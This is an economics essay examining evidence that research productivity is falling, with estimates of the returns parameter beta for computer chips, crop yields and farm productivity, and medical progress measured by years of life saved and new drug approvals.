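Bloom and colleagues also measured output by TFP in the American industry that makes semiconductors and related devices, from 1975 to 2011. TFP includes factories as an input, so it reflects their rising cost, unlike a transistor count. But it also depends on how well statisticians adjust chip prices for quality.

The paper smooths the yearly figures for total factor productivity (TFP) and compares each year's growth with research spending five years earlier, to allow time for research to reach production. It does the calculation both with and without the companies that make chipmaking equipment. Official statistics put those companies in a separate industry, which is a reason to leave them out. But if they charge less for a better machine than it is worth to a chipmaker, some of the benefit of their research appears in the chipmaker's productivity,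 which is a reason to include them.

In the 2019 appendix by Bloom and colleagues, research productivity fell by 4.6% a year when the deflator assumed that wages grew 1 percentage point faster than male graduates' income, and by 4.4% a year when the deflator was GDP per person. β was 0.3 in both cases. Adding the extra point back gives a decline of 5.6% a year for the usual deflator, male graduates' income. The rounded figures imply that TFP grew by between 13% and 18% a year, so β for the usual deflator is between 0.32 and 0.43.

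That is about twice the β for transistor counts, mostly because TFP grew less than half as fast. The annual declines are much closer, at 5.6% and 6.8%. Two quite different measures of progress therefore give fairly similar estimates of how quickly the industry had to expand its research, despite the difference in β.

### Chips since 2014

Progress in transistor density, the number of transistors in a given area of silicon, has since slowed sharply. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the leading contract manufacturer of advanced chips, began volume production of its N3E process in late 2023 and of its successor, N2, in the second half of 2025. According to TSMC figures compiled by Tom's Hardware, N2 fits 1.15 times as many transistors into the same area, for a typical mixture of logic, memory and analog circuits. SemiWiki reports a similar figure, "more than 1.15", from TSMC's conference paper. A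 gain of 15% in two years is about 7% a year. At that rate, density doubles every ten years. TSMC scheduled the next process, A16, for the second half of 2026 and expected it to increase density by another 7% to 10%.

Memory circuits stopped shrinking for a time. According to 3DTested's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, the memory cell in N3E is no smaller than in the previous generation, N5, but the cell in N2 is about 17% smaller.

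Improvements in cost have also slowed. SemiAnalysis estimated that, for one layout option in TSMC's 3-nanometer generation, transistor density rose by about 56% while the cost of a wafer rose by about 35%. A dollar therefore bought about 15% more transistors, which SemiAnalysis called the weakest improvement for a major process in more than 50 years. The price per transistor may have risen in the next generation, N2. A forum post on SemiWiki, citing media reports, put the price of an N2 wafer at $30,000 or more, compared with about $20,000 for the 3-nanometer process. With 15% more transistors on each wafer, the price per transistor would rise by about 30%. This is weak evidence about costs, because the price includes TSMC's profit at a time of very high demand, and costs tend to fall as manufacturers gain experience with a process.

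The recent evidence on research effort is descriptive. Wong, Koch and colleagues (2026) review the industry's main technical conference of 2025 in *Interconnects Beyond Copper* and write that "massive research efforts yield small incremental gains". They give no total for research spending that would extend the series beyond 2014.

The slowdown raises β even if research effort has not grown since 2014. If density is the right measure of progress, growth has fallen from 35% to 7% a year. With constant effort, research productivity would then have fallen another 5-fold by 2025, for a total decline of about 90-fold since 1971. That gives a β a little below 0.3 for the whole period. If effort instead kept growing at its earlier rate of 6.8% a year, β is slightly above 0.3.

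The recent figures also test whether β is constant, as the idea production function assumes. Soft Machines, in *Eroom's law strikes again*, argues that the industry could not keep expanding its research as fast as Moore's law required, and that this must explain a large part of the slowdown in computing power. Take the extreme case in which research effort stopped growing in 2014. With β at 0.19, growth t years later would be

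g_A = 35% / (1 + 0.19 × 0.35 × t)

which gives about 20% a year in 2025. Density has grown about a third as fast as that. A complete freeze in research effort would therefore explain only part of the slowdown, and Wong and colleagues' description hardly suggests a freeze. To bring growth down to 7% by 2025 with constant effort, β would have to have been about 1 since 2014, and higher still if effort grew. This is what one would expect near a physical limit. A constant β allows chips to improve forever with enough researchers, whereas transistors cannot become smaller than the atoms they consist of.

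Density probably exaggerates the slowdown, however. Bloom and colleagues counted transistors per chip, and manufacturers can raise that count without shrinking the transistors, by making larger chips or joining several in one package. All About Industries describes TSMC's plans as a shift from improving the individual chip to improving the whole system, including its memory and the connections between chips. Research on packaging and connections counts towards the industry's spending, but its results don't appear in the density of a single chip. A measure that included them would show faster growth since 2014 and a smaller rise in β.

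## Agriculture: crop yields and farm productivity

Counting relevant research more narrowly or broadly changes β by about 3 for crops, compared with less than 0.1 for computer chips. Crop yields grow by only around 1% a year, so a modest disagreement about research effort has a large effect on β. The choice of deflator had a large effect for the same reason.

### How the crop estimates work

Bloom and colleagues measured progress by average US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, in bushels or pounds harvested per acre planted. These yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but they vary a great deal from year to year, and bad weather or pests lower a harvest by much more than a good season raises it. To remove this noise, the economists used a Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard method that fits a smooth curve by balancing closeness to the data against how sharply the curve bends.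 They then compared each year's research effort with the growth of the smoothed yield over the next five years.

Data on research spending were harder to assemble because no single source divides it by both crop and type of research. For private companies, Bloom and colleagues had yearly spending on each type of research but not on each crop. They divided seed research among the crops using shares from earlier studies, which cover eight separate years between 1960 and 2001, and interpolated linearly between those years. They found no breakdown by crop for herbicide and pesticide research, so they estimated each crop's share by averaging its shares of crop-protection sales, public crop-protection research and private seed research.

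For public spending, Bloom and colleagues had totals for each crop, but they had a breakdown by type of research for only three years and interpolated it for the rest. Yearly totals began in 1993, and an older source supplied totals for 1969 and 1984. In 1997, where the two sources overlapped, the newer totals were only about 60% of the older ones, so they multiplied the 1969 and 1984 figures by 0.6.

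If the two sources agreed in 1969 and diverged only later, the 0.6 adjustment understates early research effort and overstates how fast it grew. The error would be largest if all seed research in 1969 was public, in which case it would add 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of effort and 0.9 to the β for corn.

### What counts as crop research

The narrow measure of effort covers research on seeds, by cross-breeding or genetic modification, including work to make plants resistant to insects or tolerant of herbicides. The broad measure adds crop protection research, mainly the development of herbicides and pesticides. Both leave out research on machinery, farm management and what happens after the harvest.

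| Crop, 1969–2009 | Research counted | Rise in effort | Effort growth, per year | Change in research productivity, per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | Seeds only | 23.0-fold | 7.8% | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn | With crop protection | 5.3-fold | 4.2% | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Soybeans | Seeds only | 23.4-fold | 7.9% | −7.3% | 6.3 |
| Soybeans | With crop protection | 7.3-fold | 5.0% | −4.4% | 3.8 |
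| Cotton | Seeds only | 10.6-fold | 5.9% | −3.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton | With crop protection | 1.7-fold | 1.3% | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| Wheat | Seeds only | 6.1-fold | 4.5% | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Wheat | With crop protection | 2.0-fold | 1.7% | −3.3% | 3.7 |

Both rows for a crop use the same yields, so their β values differ only because they count different research. Including research on crop protection lowers the average β from 5.7 to 2.8. Across all eight estimates, the definition of research accounts for about a third of the variance, and cotton accounts for most of the rest. Among corn, soybeans and wheat alone, the definition accounts for more than 90%, because these crops have very similar values of β when the same research is counted.

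The broad measure grows more slowly because crop protection was already a large field in 1969, when seed research was small. For corn, seed research grew 23-fold while the combined total grew 5.3-fold, so seed research can have been at most about a quarter of the total in 1969.

The broad measure seems to better reflect what yield growth costs. Insect-resistant seed controls pests that farmers previously controlled with sprays, so when a company moves research money from sprays to seeds, the narrow measure includes the new seed spending without the spray spending it replaced. Crop protection is also too large to leave out. *The Geography of Private Sector Agricultural Innovation in the USA* (2026), which uses an updated version of the same private spending data, puts it at 32% of private research on farm inputs, compared with 27% for seeds and biotechnology.

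Cotton's negative β would mean that research gets easier as yields rise. The estimate is negative because cotton yields were growing almost three times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning, while research effort on the broad measure rose only 1.7-fold. Dividing the growth of effort by average yield growth, which ignores the acceleration, gives a β of about 4.3 for seed research only and 1.0 with crop protection included. Because the sign of β depends on the formula, the estimate is weak evidence about cotton research. Clancy, who writes the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, notes that research on cotton and wheat stayed roughly constant for long periods, whereas research on corn and soybeans grew strongly on either measure.

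### Farm productivity as a whole

Yield is only a partial measure of progress. The agricultural economist Lusk explains in *The slowdown in agricultural productivity growth and its causes* that yield is one output divided by one input, such as bushels of corn per acre, while total factor productivity (TFP) compares all outputs with all inputs. A farmer who gets 10% more corn by using 10% more of everything except land raises yield by much more than TFP. A bigger tractor that lets one worker do the job of two raises TFP but may leave yield unchanged.

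From 1910 to 2007, American farmers increased output almost entirely by raising productivity. Output grew by 1.58% a year while inputs grew by only 0.16%, according to *The Drivers of U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth*.

Bloom and colleagues compared US farm TFP with total agricultural research spending. Measured against US research from 1970 to 2007, research productivity fell by about 3.7% a year and β is 2.2. Measured against global research from 1980 to 2010, it fell by about 5.5% a year and β is 3.3. TFP grew by about 1.7% a year in both periods, so the difference in β comes from the different rates of decline in research productivity.

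American farmers benefit from foreign research, so the US figure leaves out some of the effort behind their progress. But the global figure includes research on crops, soils and pests that American farms do not have. The dates may also matter, because farm productivity growth slowed from 2.12% a year between 1950 and 1990 to 1.16% between 1990 and 2007. The later period gives more weight to the slowdown.

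### Research as a stock of knowledge

The agricultural economists Julian Alston and Philip Pardey reject the inference that Bloom and colleagues draw from such figures. In a 2022 staff paper, *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, they deny that productivity growth per unit of research measures the productivity of researchers. They accept that research effort has risen far more than productivity growth. In their own national series, the ratio fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005, close to the published 41-fold decline.

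Their main objection concerns time. Bloom and colleagues compare research with growth in the same year or the next five, but a new crop variety can take decades to develop and spread, and it eventually goes out of use. Agricultural economists therefore treat research as adding to a stock of useful knowledge, K. With R for research spending, c for a constant and ε for an elasticity:

TFP = c × K^ε

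K = w₀ × R(this year) + w₁ × R(last year) + w₂ × R(two years ago) + …

The weights, w, start near zero, rise as farmers adopt the results, then fall back to zero as newer technology replaces them. This takes 35 years in one standard version and 50 in another, by Alston and colleagues. *Research Lags Revisited*, which uses data on US states and the histories of particular crop varieties and machines, also supports longer lags than studies of industrial research usually assume.

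Suppose a country spends the same amount on research every year. Once old research drops out of use as fast as new research comes in, the stock of knowledge stops growing, and so does productivity. All new research then goes into replacing what has dropped out. Alston and Pardey stress that this happens even if the weights never change, so that each dollar adds as much to the stock as it did before. Growth per researcher could therefore fall to zero even though research was, in this sense, as productive as ever.

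### How much the stock model changes

This argument changes the meaning of "research productivity" more than it changes β. The idea production function from the first section also implies a stock of knowledge. With λ = 1, it gives

yearly change in A = α × A^(1−β) × S

Multiplying both sides by A^(β−1) and adding up over time gives, apart from a starting constant,

A^β = α × β × (all research effort to date)

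A is therefore proportional to the stock of past research raised to the power 1/β. This is Alston and Pardey's first equation with ε = 1/β, assuming that research takes effect immediately and does not depreciate. An ε below 1 already implies diminishing returns, because doubling productivity requires more than doubling that stock.

Alston and Pardey report estimates of ε from a study by Wang, Alston and Pardey of US public farm research. Their preferred version gives 0.307, which corresponds to a β of 3.3. Versions in which knowledge wears out by 10% or 15% a year give 0.23 and 0.21, or a β between 4 and 5. These β values are at least as high as the 2.2 and 3.3 for farm TFP. The comparison is loose because the preferred version also includes a trend of 0.8% a year unconnected with the knowledge stock, which may partly reflect private research. With that trend, the stock must grow by 2.9%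 a year to keep farm productivity growing at 1.7%, while a β of 2.2 requires effort to grow by 3.7%.

The same study also tests what it calls the Romer–Bloom model. This model fits less well and gives a negative effect of research on productivity, which makes no sense. But it assumes constant research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it. They reject that assumption too, so the model's failure is no evidence against a positive β.

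Lags would change the crop estimates only if research had grown at a different rate in earlier decades, because moving steadily growing effort back 20 years leaves its growth rate, and therefore β, the same. If the research behind corn yields had grown by 5% a year instead of 7.8%, the seeds-only β would fall from 7.2 to about 5.2. Because the growth of corn yields slowed 2.3-fold, research productivity would have been constant only if the relevant effort had shrunk by about 2% a year. That would be hard to reconcile with the long expansion of farm research after the Second World War that Alston and Pardey describe.

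Lags offer another explanation for the slowdown in farm productivity. USDA's Economic Research Service reports in *Agricultural Research and Productivity* that public research spending has generally grown slowly since about 1980. If research takes decades to have its full effect, this slow growth would have held back productivity growth after 1990 even if β had not changed. Alston and Pardey find that the knowledge stock tracks farm productivity much more closely than yearly spending does. Private companies partly offset the slow growth in public spending, nearly doubling their inflation-adjusted spending on farm and food research between 2003 and 2013. If the lags are long, much of that increase would have affected yields only after the period Bloom and colleagues studied.

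The two approaches differ more sharply on what happens when research stops growing. With a β of 3.3 and no depreciation, freezing research effort when productivity is growing by 1.7% a year would still leave growth of about 0.4% a year after 50 years. In the 50-year lag model, growth from research would have stopped by then, and a sudden increase in research would take decades to have its full effect. Alston and Pardey's model thus predicts lower long-run growth from a fixed research staff, even though they deny that ideas are getting harder to find.

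### Research that only keeps yields from falling

Pests and diseases evolve, and the climate changes, so a variety that resists a fungus today may not resist it in ten years. Replacing such varieties just to keep yields from falling is called maintenance research. Alston and Pardey cite work by the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, who showed that American wheat farming needed a steady supply of new varieties as it moved north and west into harsher conditions. Innovation therefore continued in that period even though yields were flat.

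Growth accounting omits the yield losses that maintenance research prevents. Suppose corn yield growth fell from 2% to 0.9% a year, and that without research yields would have dropped by 1% a year throughout. Researchers' total contribution then fell from 3% to 1.9% a year, a smaller proportional fall than in measured growth. Counting the prevented losses would lower the β for corn from 4.5 to about 3.9 on the broad measure.

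Maintenance could explain the whole decline only if the need for it had grown enormously. Research effort on the broad measure rose 5.3-fold, so constant research productivity would require the total contribution to rise from at least 2% to 10.6% a year. Since measured growth was 0.9%, by the end of the period yields would have to fall by nearly 10% a year without research, enough to cut them by almost two-thirds over a decade.

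The need for maintenance research may still be growing. According to Weltagrarbericht's *Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology*, resistant pests, global warming and more intensive farming will require major new investment in pest and disease control. A forecast of how many researchers will be needed to raise yields should include maintenance research, so the uncorrected β is more relevant there, as long as maintenance needs keep growing as they did in the past.

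### Counting wheat varieties

Alston and Pardey's most direct evidence is a count of new wheat varieties rather than a measure of yield. They use a century of planting records from 16 states and define a variety as new during its first three years of commercial use. Farmers adopted about eight new varieties a year in the mid-1950s, 20 to 30 a year between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. Applications for legal protection of new varieties, available since 1971, show a similar recent rise.

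They compare these counts with three measures of research input. The number of wheat-breeding scientists stayed at around 200. Yearly spending rose from less than $100 million in the early 1970s to about $135 million in the late 2010s, at 2019 prices. The knowledge stock, which they consider the best measure, grew from $22 million in 1970 to $106 million in 2017. New varieties per dollar of knowledge stock declined until the early 1990s, levelled off, and rose after about 2000. The recent record looks even better when measured per scientist or per dollar of yearly spending.

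This is good evidence that breeders can produce new varieties at least as easily as before, but not that they can raise yields as easily. Alston and Pardey note that wheat yields have grown only linearly, so the percentage gain each year has shrunk while the number of new varieties has multiplied. Each new variety must therefore add a smaller percentage to the national yield, partly because farmers plant a wider range of varieties suited to local conditions. Alston and Pardey also say they would object much less to a paper limited to whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

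Linear yield growth alone doesn't explain the decline in the other figures. If a fixed research staff added the same number of bushels every year, β would be 1. For corn, the broad measure implies that the yearly gain in bushels per researcher fell by a factor of about 7.

Applying Alston and Pardey's inputs to wheat yields also gives a positive β. Yield growth roughly halved between 1969 and 2009, so even with a constant number of scientists, β would be about 1.8. Using the knowledge stock as the input instead, which grew by about 3.3% a year, β would be about 5.5. Bloom and colleagues' broad measure gives 3.7, which is between these two estimates.

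The number of scientists is uncertain. Alston and Pardey had direct figures only for the public sector. They estimated private wheat research from wheat's share of the value of farm production, and assumed that companies spend as much per scientist as public institutions do. Bloom and colleagues divided private spending among crops differently and found a 6.1-fold rise in research on wheat seed. This disagreement affects β about as much as the disagreement over lags does.

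An OECD essay reviewing the wider debate finds considerable agreement that constant research effort has not produced constant percentage gains, in corn yields or elsewhere.

### Rates of return

Alston and Pardey offer the rate of return as another measure of research productivity. They cite a 2019 review of 3,426 estimates from 492 studies, which found that recent returns to agricultural research "appear as high as ever". The National Academies estimate that research by state agricultural experiment stations produces an average of $32 in benefits for each dollar spent, with a range of $10 to $69 across states. The figure for the Department of Agriculture's own research is $17.50.

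High returns are compatible with a high β, because a 1% improvement is worth more when farms produce more. US farm output grew about 4.6-fold between 1910 and 2007. At constant prices, a 1% gain in 2007 was worth about 4.6 times as much as in 1910, so a dollar of research could have produced less than a quarter of the percentage gain and still earned the same return. Returns measure whether more research is worth paying for, but not how many more researchers the next 1% gain will take.

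*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) finds a similar combination of high returns and slow growth in US manufacturing. Using Census Bureau data from 1976 to 2018, it finds that the effect of research on productivity has risen sharply but that its results also become obsolete faster. If part of a company's gain comes from making rivals' technology out of date, the company can gain more from its research while the industry as a whole gains less. The same might be true of wheat, where the average age of the varieties in use fell from 16 years in 1960 to 9.3 in 2019. Alston and Pardey attribute this turnover to breeders responding to changing pests, climate and demand, but seed companies may also be replacing varieties that still work.

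## Medicine: deaths averted and drugs approved

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues report yearly declines in research productivity but no β. They measure medical progress in years of life instead of percentage growth, and research effort by the number of scientific papers instead of spending divided by a wage. For cancer as a whole, research productivity falls 0.6% a year if all papers count as research effort and 5.1% a year if only clinical trials do.

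### Years of life saved

People who escape one disease eventually die of something else, so a fall in cancer deaths adds only a limited number of years to the average life. To calculate that number, Bloom and colleagues start with a simple case in which everyone faces a constant yearly risk of dying from cancer, δ₁, and a constant yearly risk of dying from anything else, δ₂. The average number of years a person has left is then

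LE = 1 / (δ₁ + δ₂)

A small fall in δ₁ raises LE by the size of the fall divided by (δ₁ + δ₂)², which rearranges to

years of life saved = [δ₁ / (δ₁ + δ₂)] × LE × (percentage fall in δ₁)

The term in brackets is cancer's share of all deaths. LE is also the number of years lost per cancer death, because in this simple case a person who avoids dying of cancer can expect to live as many more years as anyone else.

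Suppose the yearly risk of dying is 1% from cancer and 3% from everything else. People then have 25 years left on average, and cancer causes a quarter of deaths. If the cancer risk falls by 2%, from 1% to 0.98%, the gain is 0.25 × 25 × 0.02 = 0.125 years per person, or 125 years per 1,000 people.

Real death rates rise steeply with age. Bloom and colleagues cite a proof by the demographers James Vaupel and Vladimir Canudas-Romo that the same three terms apply with any number of diseases and any age pattern. The full formula includes an often small correction for mortality falling faster at some ages than at others.

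The formula has some diminishing returns built in. If researchers had already halved the cancer risk in the example to 0.5%, another 2% fall would save only 82 years per 1,000 people, because fewer people would be dying of cancer. A fixed research staff that cut cancer mortality by 2% every year would therefore appear about a third less productive once it had halved the risk.

Bloom and colleagues measure the fall in mortality differently for heart disease and cancer. For heart disease, they use the death rate among people aged 55 to 64, which also falls when fewer people develop the disease. For cancer, they use the share of patients aged 50 and over who survive five years after diagnosis. Earlier diagnosis can raise that share, but preventing cancer does not.

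### Why medicine has no β

Life expectancy, unlike most economic quantities, does not grow exponentially. In the United States it rose by 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Bloom and colleagues see no slowdown since 1950. They also cite Oeppen and Vaupel's finding that the life expectancy of women in the world's longest-lived country has risen by a steady 2.4 years per decade since 1840. Bloom and colleagues therefore treat a constant number of years gained as the medical equivalent of constant percentage growth.

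This test is easier to pass than the one used for chips and crops, because a fixed research staff only has to add the same number of years of life each year, rather than the same percentage gain. The objection to defining ideas as percentage gains, raised by critics such as Guzey and colleagues, therefore does not apply here.

The easier test makes β meaningless, because calculating β requires a growth rate of output. Unlike a growth rate, a gain in life expectancy depends on the units used to measure it. If research productivity fell by 5% a year while life expectancy rose by 0.18 years, dividing the first number by the second would give 28 with output in years and 2.3 with output in months. Using percentage growth in life expectancy would avoid this problem, but 0.18 years is only 0.24% of a 75-year life, so β would be about 20, mostly because human lifespans grow so slowly.

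### Papers and trials as research effort

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by counting papers because research spending is hard to split by disease. PubMed, a database run by the US National Library of Medicine, labels each paper with the diseases it concerns. Their broad measure is the number of papers labeled with a disease, and their narrow measure is the number of those also labeled as clinical trials.

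Economists more often treat papers as an output of research than as an input. Using them as an input assumes that an average paper takes as much research effort as it used to. Clancy's review gives this assumption some support, reporting that the number of papers per author barely changed through the 20th century and has risen slightly since. The number of papers therefore roughly tracks the number of scientists, but it leaves out any growth in equipment per scientist.

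| Disease and period | Research counted | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | Decline per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Publications | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 0.6% |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Clinical trials | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold | 5.1% |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Publications | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 6.8% |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Clinical trials | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold | 10.1% |
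| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Publications | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 3.7% |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Clinical trials | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold | 7.2% |

The summary table in the 2017 paper gives different rates in two cases, 5.7% for all cancers by trials and 6.1% for breast cancer by publications. The rates above match the total declines, because over 31 years a 4.8-fold fall is 5.1% a year and an 8.2-fold fall is 6.8% a year.

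If research productivity keeps falling as time passes, rather than as medicine advances, research effort would have to grow to keep saving the same number of years of life from cancer each year. Over a decade, it would have to rise 1.7-fold if measured by the number of trials, but only 1.06-fold if measured by the number of publications. For breast cancer, the trial measure implies a 2.7-fold rise.

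The two middle columns show that the years saved each year hardly changed for heart disease, so almost all of the measured decline comes from the growing number of papers and trials. For cancer as a whole, the years saved each year nearly tripled, which offset most of the growth in publications.

That tripling depends on the starting date. Years saved from cancer rose from roughly 20 per 1,000 people in 1975 to more than 100 around 1990, then fell to about 60 in the 2000s. Research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and fell afterwards. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. That is a decline of about 10% a year, twice the rate for the whole period. For breast cancer, the figure fell from around 16 years to less than one.

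The rise in the 1970s and early 1980s does not fit the idea production function, in which a positive β makes research harder from the start. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields may become easier to find before they become harder. A forecast from the cancer figures would therefore depend heavily on whether such a rise could happen again.

Clancy points out that years of life saved, unlike measures such as transistor counts, reflect successive kinds of treatment, from antibiotics to gene therapy. They therefore include the benefit of moving to a new technology when an old one is exhausted, but research productivity still declined.

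### How reliable are the trial counts?

For each disease, the decline is faster when measured by trials than by publications, because PubMed labels a growing share of papers as trials. For all cancers, that share quadrupled between 1975 and 2006. *Counting Clinical Trials* (Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller, 2024) argues that the label is unreliable because it covers many papers that only discuss trials, such as literature reviews, and these have multiplied.

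To recount the trials, they labeled about 3,000 papers by hand and tested how well language models could reproduce those labels. They then had GPT-4 label 64,000 abstracts and used these to train smaller models, which classified the remaining papers. They found about 152,000 trials of medicines published between 2010 and 2022. The number of trials per year was essentially flat, while the number of other papers that cite trials rose substantially. The share of trials with public funding and the number of citations from leading journals also hardly changed.

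Durvasula and colleagues conclude that the reported growth in trials is an artifact of poor classification, but their evidence supports this only for the years after 2010, and the cancer estimates end in 2006. They start there because journals standardized trial reporting during the 1990s and 2000s, which makes earlier counts hard to compare. The same problem affects Bloom and colleagues' series, since better reporting would make trials easier to identify and so exaggerate the growth in their number.

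The trial counts may also err in the other direction. The number of papers with the general "clinical trial" label fell from 19,937 in 2005 to 7,518 in 2006, apparently because librarians switched to more specific labels. If the cancer series includes this break, it undercounts trials in its final years and understates the decline in research productivity. The publication counts avoid both problems, but they include reviews, which have grown in number.

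Even an accurate count would weight all trials equally. Budish, Roin and Williams find in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* that private cancer research favors short projects. Trials of treatments for late-stage cancer finish sooner than trials of early treatment or prevention, so companies run more of them than patients' interests would justify. Late-stage patients usually have fewer years to gain. If this bias grew over time, years of life saved per trial would fall even if good ideas were no scarcer. The study's abstract reports the bias but no trend in it.

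### What else lowers mortality

Americans also live longer because fewer smoke, doctors find diseases earlier and more patients can get treatment. The effect of these changes on the estimates depends on their timing. If research caused half of the gain every year, measured research productivity would be twice its true level but would fall at the same rate.

For heart disease, outside causes cannot plausibly explain the whole decline in research productivity. The total years of life saved each year stayed about flat while the number of trials rose 24-fold. If productivity had been constant, research could have caused at most 4% of the gain in 1968, even if it caused all of the gain in 2011. The limit for 1968 is 19% if research effort is measured by publications instead. Research's share of the gain may well have risen by a smaller amount, since the decline in smoking contributed to the early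 gains. But medical research established that smoking is dangerous, so it is debatable whether the decline in smoking counts as an outside cause.

Earlier diagnosis is a bigger problem for the cancer figures. A patient diagnosed at 67 who dies at 71 counts as a death within five years. If screening had found the same tumor at 65, the patient would count as a five-year survivor despite still dying at 71. Screening also finds slow-growing tumors that would never have killed anyone, which raises the survival rate further.

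Mammograms and the blood test for prostate cancer came into wide use in the United States in the 1980s and early 1990s. The spread of these tests may explain part of the peak in years saved around 1990. If so, the earlier rise in research productivity and the later fall were both smaller than they appear.

Changes in how common a disease is can also distort estimates of how much research reduces deaths. *The Impact of Biomedical Research on U.S. Cancer Mortality* compares different cancers and finds that the number of papers grows fastest for cancers that are becoming more common. A study that ignored this would underestimate the effect of research. The heart disease death rate has this problem, but the five-year cancer survival rate largely avoids it because it covers only people who already have cancer.

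### Lags between research and deaths

Bloom and colleagues compare each year's gains with the papers published in the same year, although new research takes much longer than a year to change treatment. *The Long-run Impact of New Medical Ideas on Cancer Survival and Mortality* (Lichtenberg, 2018) compares types of cancer and finds that five-year survival rises with the novelty of research published 12 to 24 years earlier. In another study, Lichtenberg (2018) finds that cancer deaths before age 75 fall with the number of research-supported articles published 9 to 15 years earlier.

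As with crops, a lag does not change the rate of decline if research effort grows steadily. It matters more for the peak around 1990, which would reflect ideas published between 1966 and 1978 if Lichtenberg's longer lags are right. In that case, the peak may have come from doctors adopting a good earlier generation of treatments in the 1980s, rather than from researchers being unusually productive in that decade.

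The link between research and deaths is also stronger for some diseases than for others. The National Academies' *Measuring the Impacts of Federal Investments in Research* (2011) describes a study that compared mortality with earlier funding by the US National Institutes of Health between 1954 and 2004. The study found a relationship for heart disease and stroke, but weaker evidence of one for cancer and diabetes.

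### New drugs per unit of research

Counting new drugs avoids most of these problems, since a drug has an approval date and companies report what they spend on research. Bloom and colleagues count the new molecular entities that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each year, which are drugs with an active ingredient it had not approved before. The output is again an absolute number, so research productivity is constant if the same research effort yields the same number of drugs each year.

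Spending comes from a yearly survey by the drug industry's trade association, divided by the usual wage series. The survey covers its members' research in the United States and abroad, but not the foreign research of foreign companies. In the 2019 appendix, Bloom and colleagues report that effort rose 9-fold from 1970, while research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered, leaving it 5-fold lower in 2014. The average decline over the whole period was 3.5% a year, or about 2.5% with either of their alternative deflators. (They give the growth of effort as 6.0% a year, which would fit a 9-fold rise by 2007. Over the 44 years to 2014, a 9-fold rise is 5.0% a year.)

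The decline began well before 1970. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, halving every nine years. Scannell and colleagues named the trend Eroom's law in 2012, spelling Moore's name backwards. Adjusting for wages instead of prices would reduce the fall to about 60-fold if real research wages grew by 0.8% a year throughout, the rate Growiec and colleagues found for later decades.

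Companies could keep raising research spending because their profits grew too. In the early 1960s, the industry's net income was about twice its research spending, but Scannell finds that research spending now exceeds net income. The return on shareholders' capital has fallen since about 2000 to roughly the level of other industries, so drug companies are less able to offset falling research productivity by spending more.

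### Approvals and costs since 2010

The FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs in most years before 2010, and the number has roughly doubled since. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) lists 46 approvals by its drug center in 2025, about the average for the past ten years. *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far* (Hume, 2026) counted another 46 by mid-October 2026, and *FDA News Recap* (Brooks, 2026) puts 22 of this year's approvals in the third quarter. At that pace the year would end with about 60, close to the record of 59 set in 2018.

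Single years are a poor basis for measuring research productivity. The FDA approved 22 drugs in 2016 and 59 in 2018, so the choice between those two end points changes the result 2.7-fold. Similar year-to-year variation may explain part of the difference between the 11-fold fall by 2007 and the 5-fold fall by 2014.

Evidence on costs is older and less consistent. Durvasula and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aylin Sertkaya and others, based on FDA records and contracts with trial sites, which found that the cost of developing a drug was roughly constant between 2000 and 2018. The widely quoted estimates of rising costs come from a few companies' internal records, which outsiders cannot check. There is also no good price index for clinical trials, so it is hard to say how much of any change in cost is inflation.

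Durvasula and colleagues see too little evidence to reject constant productivity in drug research since 2010, given flat costs and a flat number of trials. This does not contradict the fall in productivity over the previous 60 years that Eroom's law describes, and Scannell also dates the end of that fall to about 2010.

Approvals have hardly changed since 2014, so whether the recovery has lasted depends on research effort since then. If effort stayed level, research productivity in 2025 was 4 to 5 times lower than in 1970. If effort kept growing by 5% a year, it rose 1.7-fold, which would make research productivity about 8 times lower than in 1970 and erase more than half of the recovery.

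### Why drugs became more expensive to find

Scannell's main explanation is that new drugs have to compete with old ones. When a drug's patent expires, its price typically falls to around 10% of the original, but it works as well as before. Generics have grown from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% today. A company therefore has little to gain from a slightly better antidepressant, so research moves to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where it has usually failed.

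On this account, past success makes the next useful drug harder to produce, even if ideas for new drugs are as plentiful as ever. This is the kind of diminishing return that β is meant to measure.

The same process uses up good ways of testing drugs. Researchers choose which compounds to try in patients by first testing them in animals, cells or computer models. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so they led to effective drugs, which then removed much of the reason to use the tests again. The remaining diseases are those for which the tests predict poorly. About 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, chosen largely with laboratory models that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considers inadequate.

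This also explains why cheaper tools did not reverse the trend. Between 1950 and 2010, DNA sequencing, automated screening and computational chemistry became far cheaper or more powerful. Scannell argues that a test which ranks compounds correctly is usually worth more than being able to screen tens or hundreds of times as many. Companies have little incentive to develop better tests, because once a trial shows that a new approach works, competitors can copy it without paying for the test. More researchers would help much less if they mainly produced more compounds for the same poor tests.

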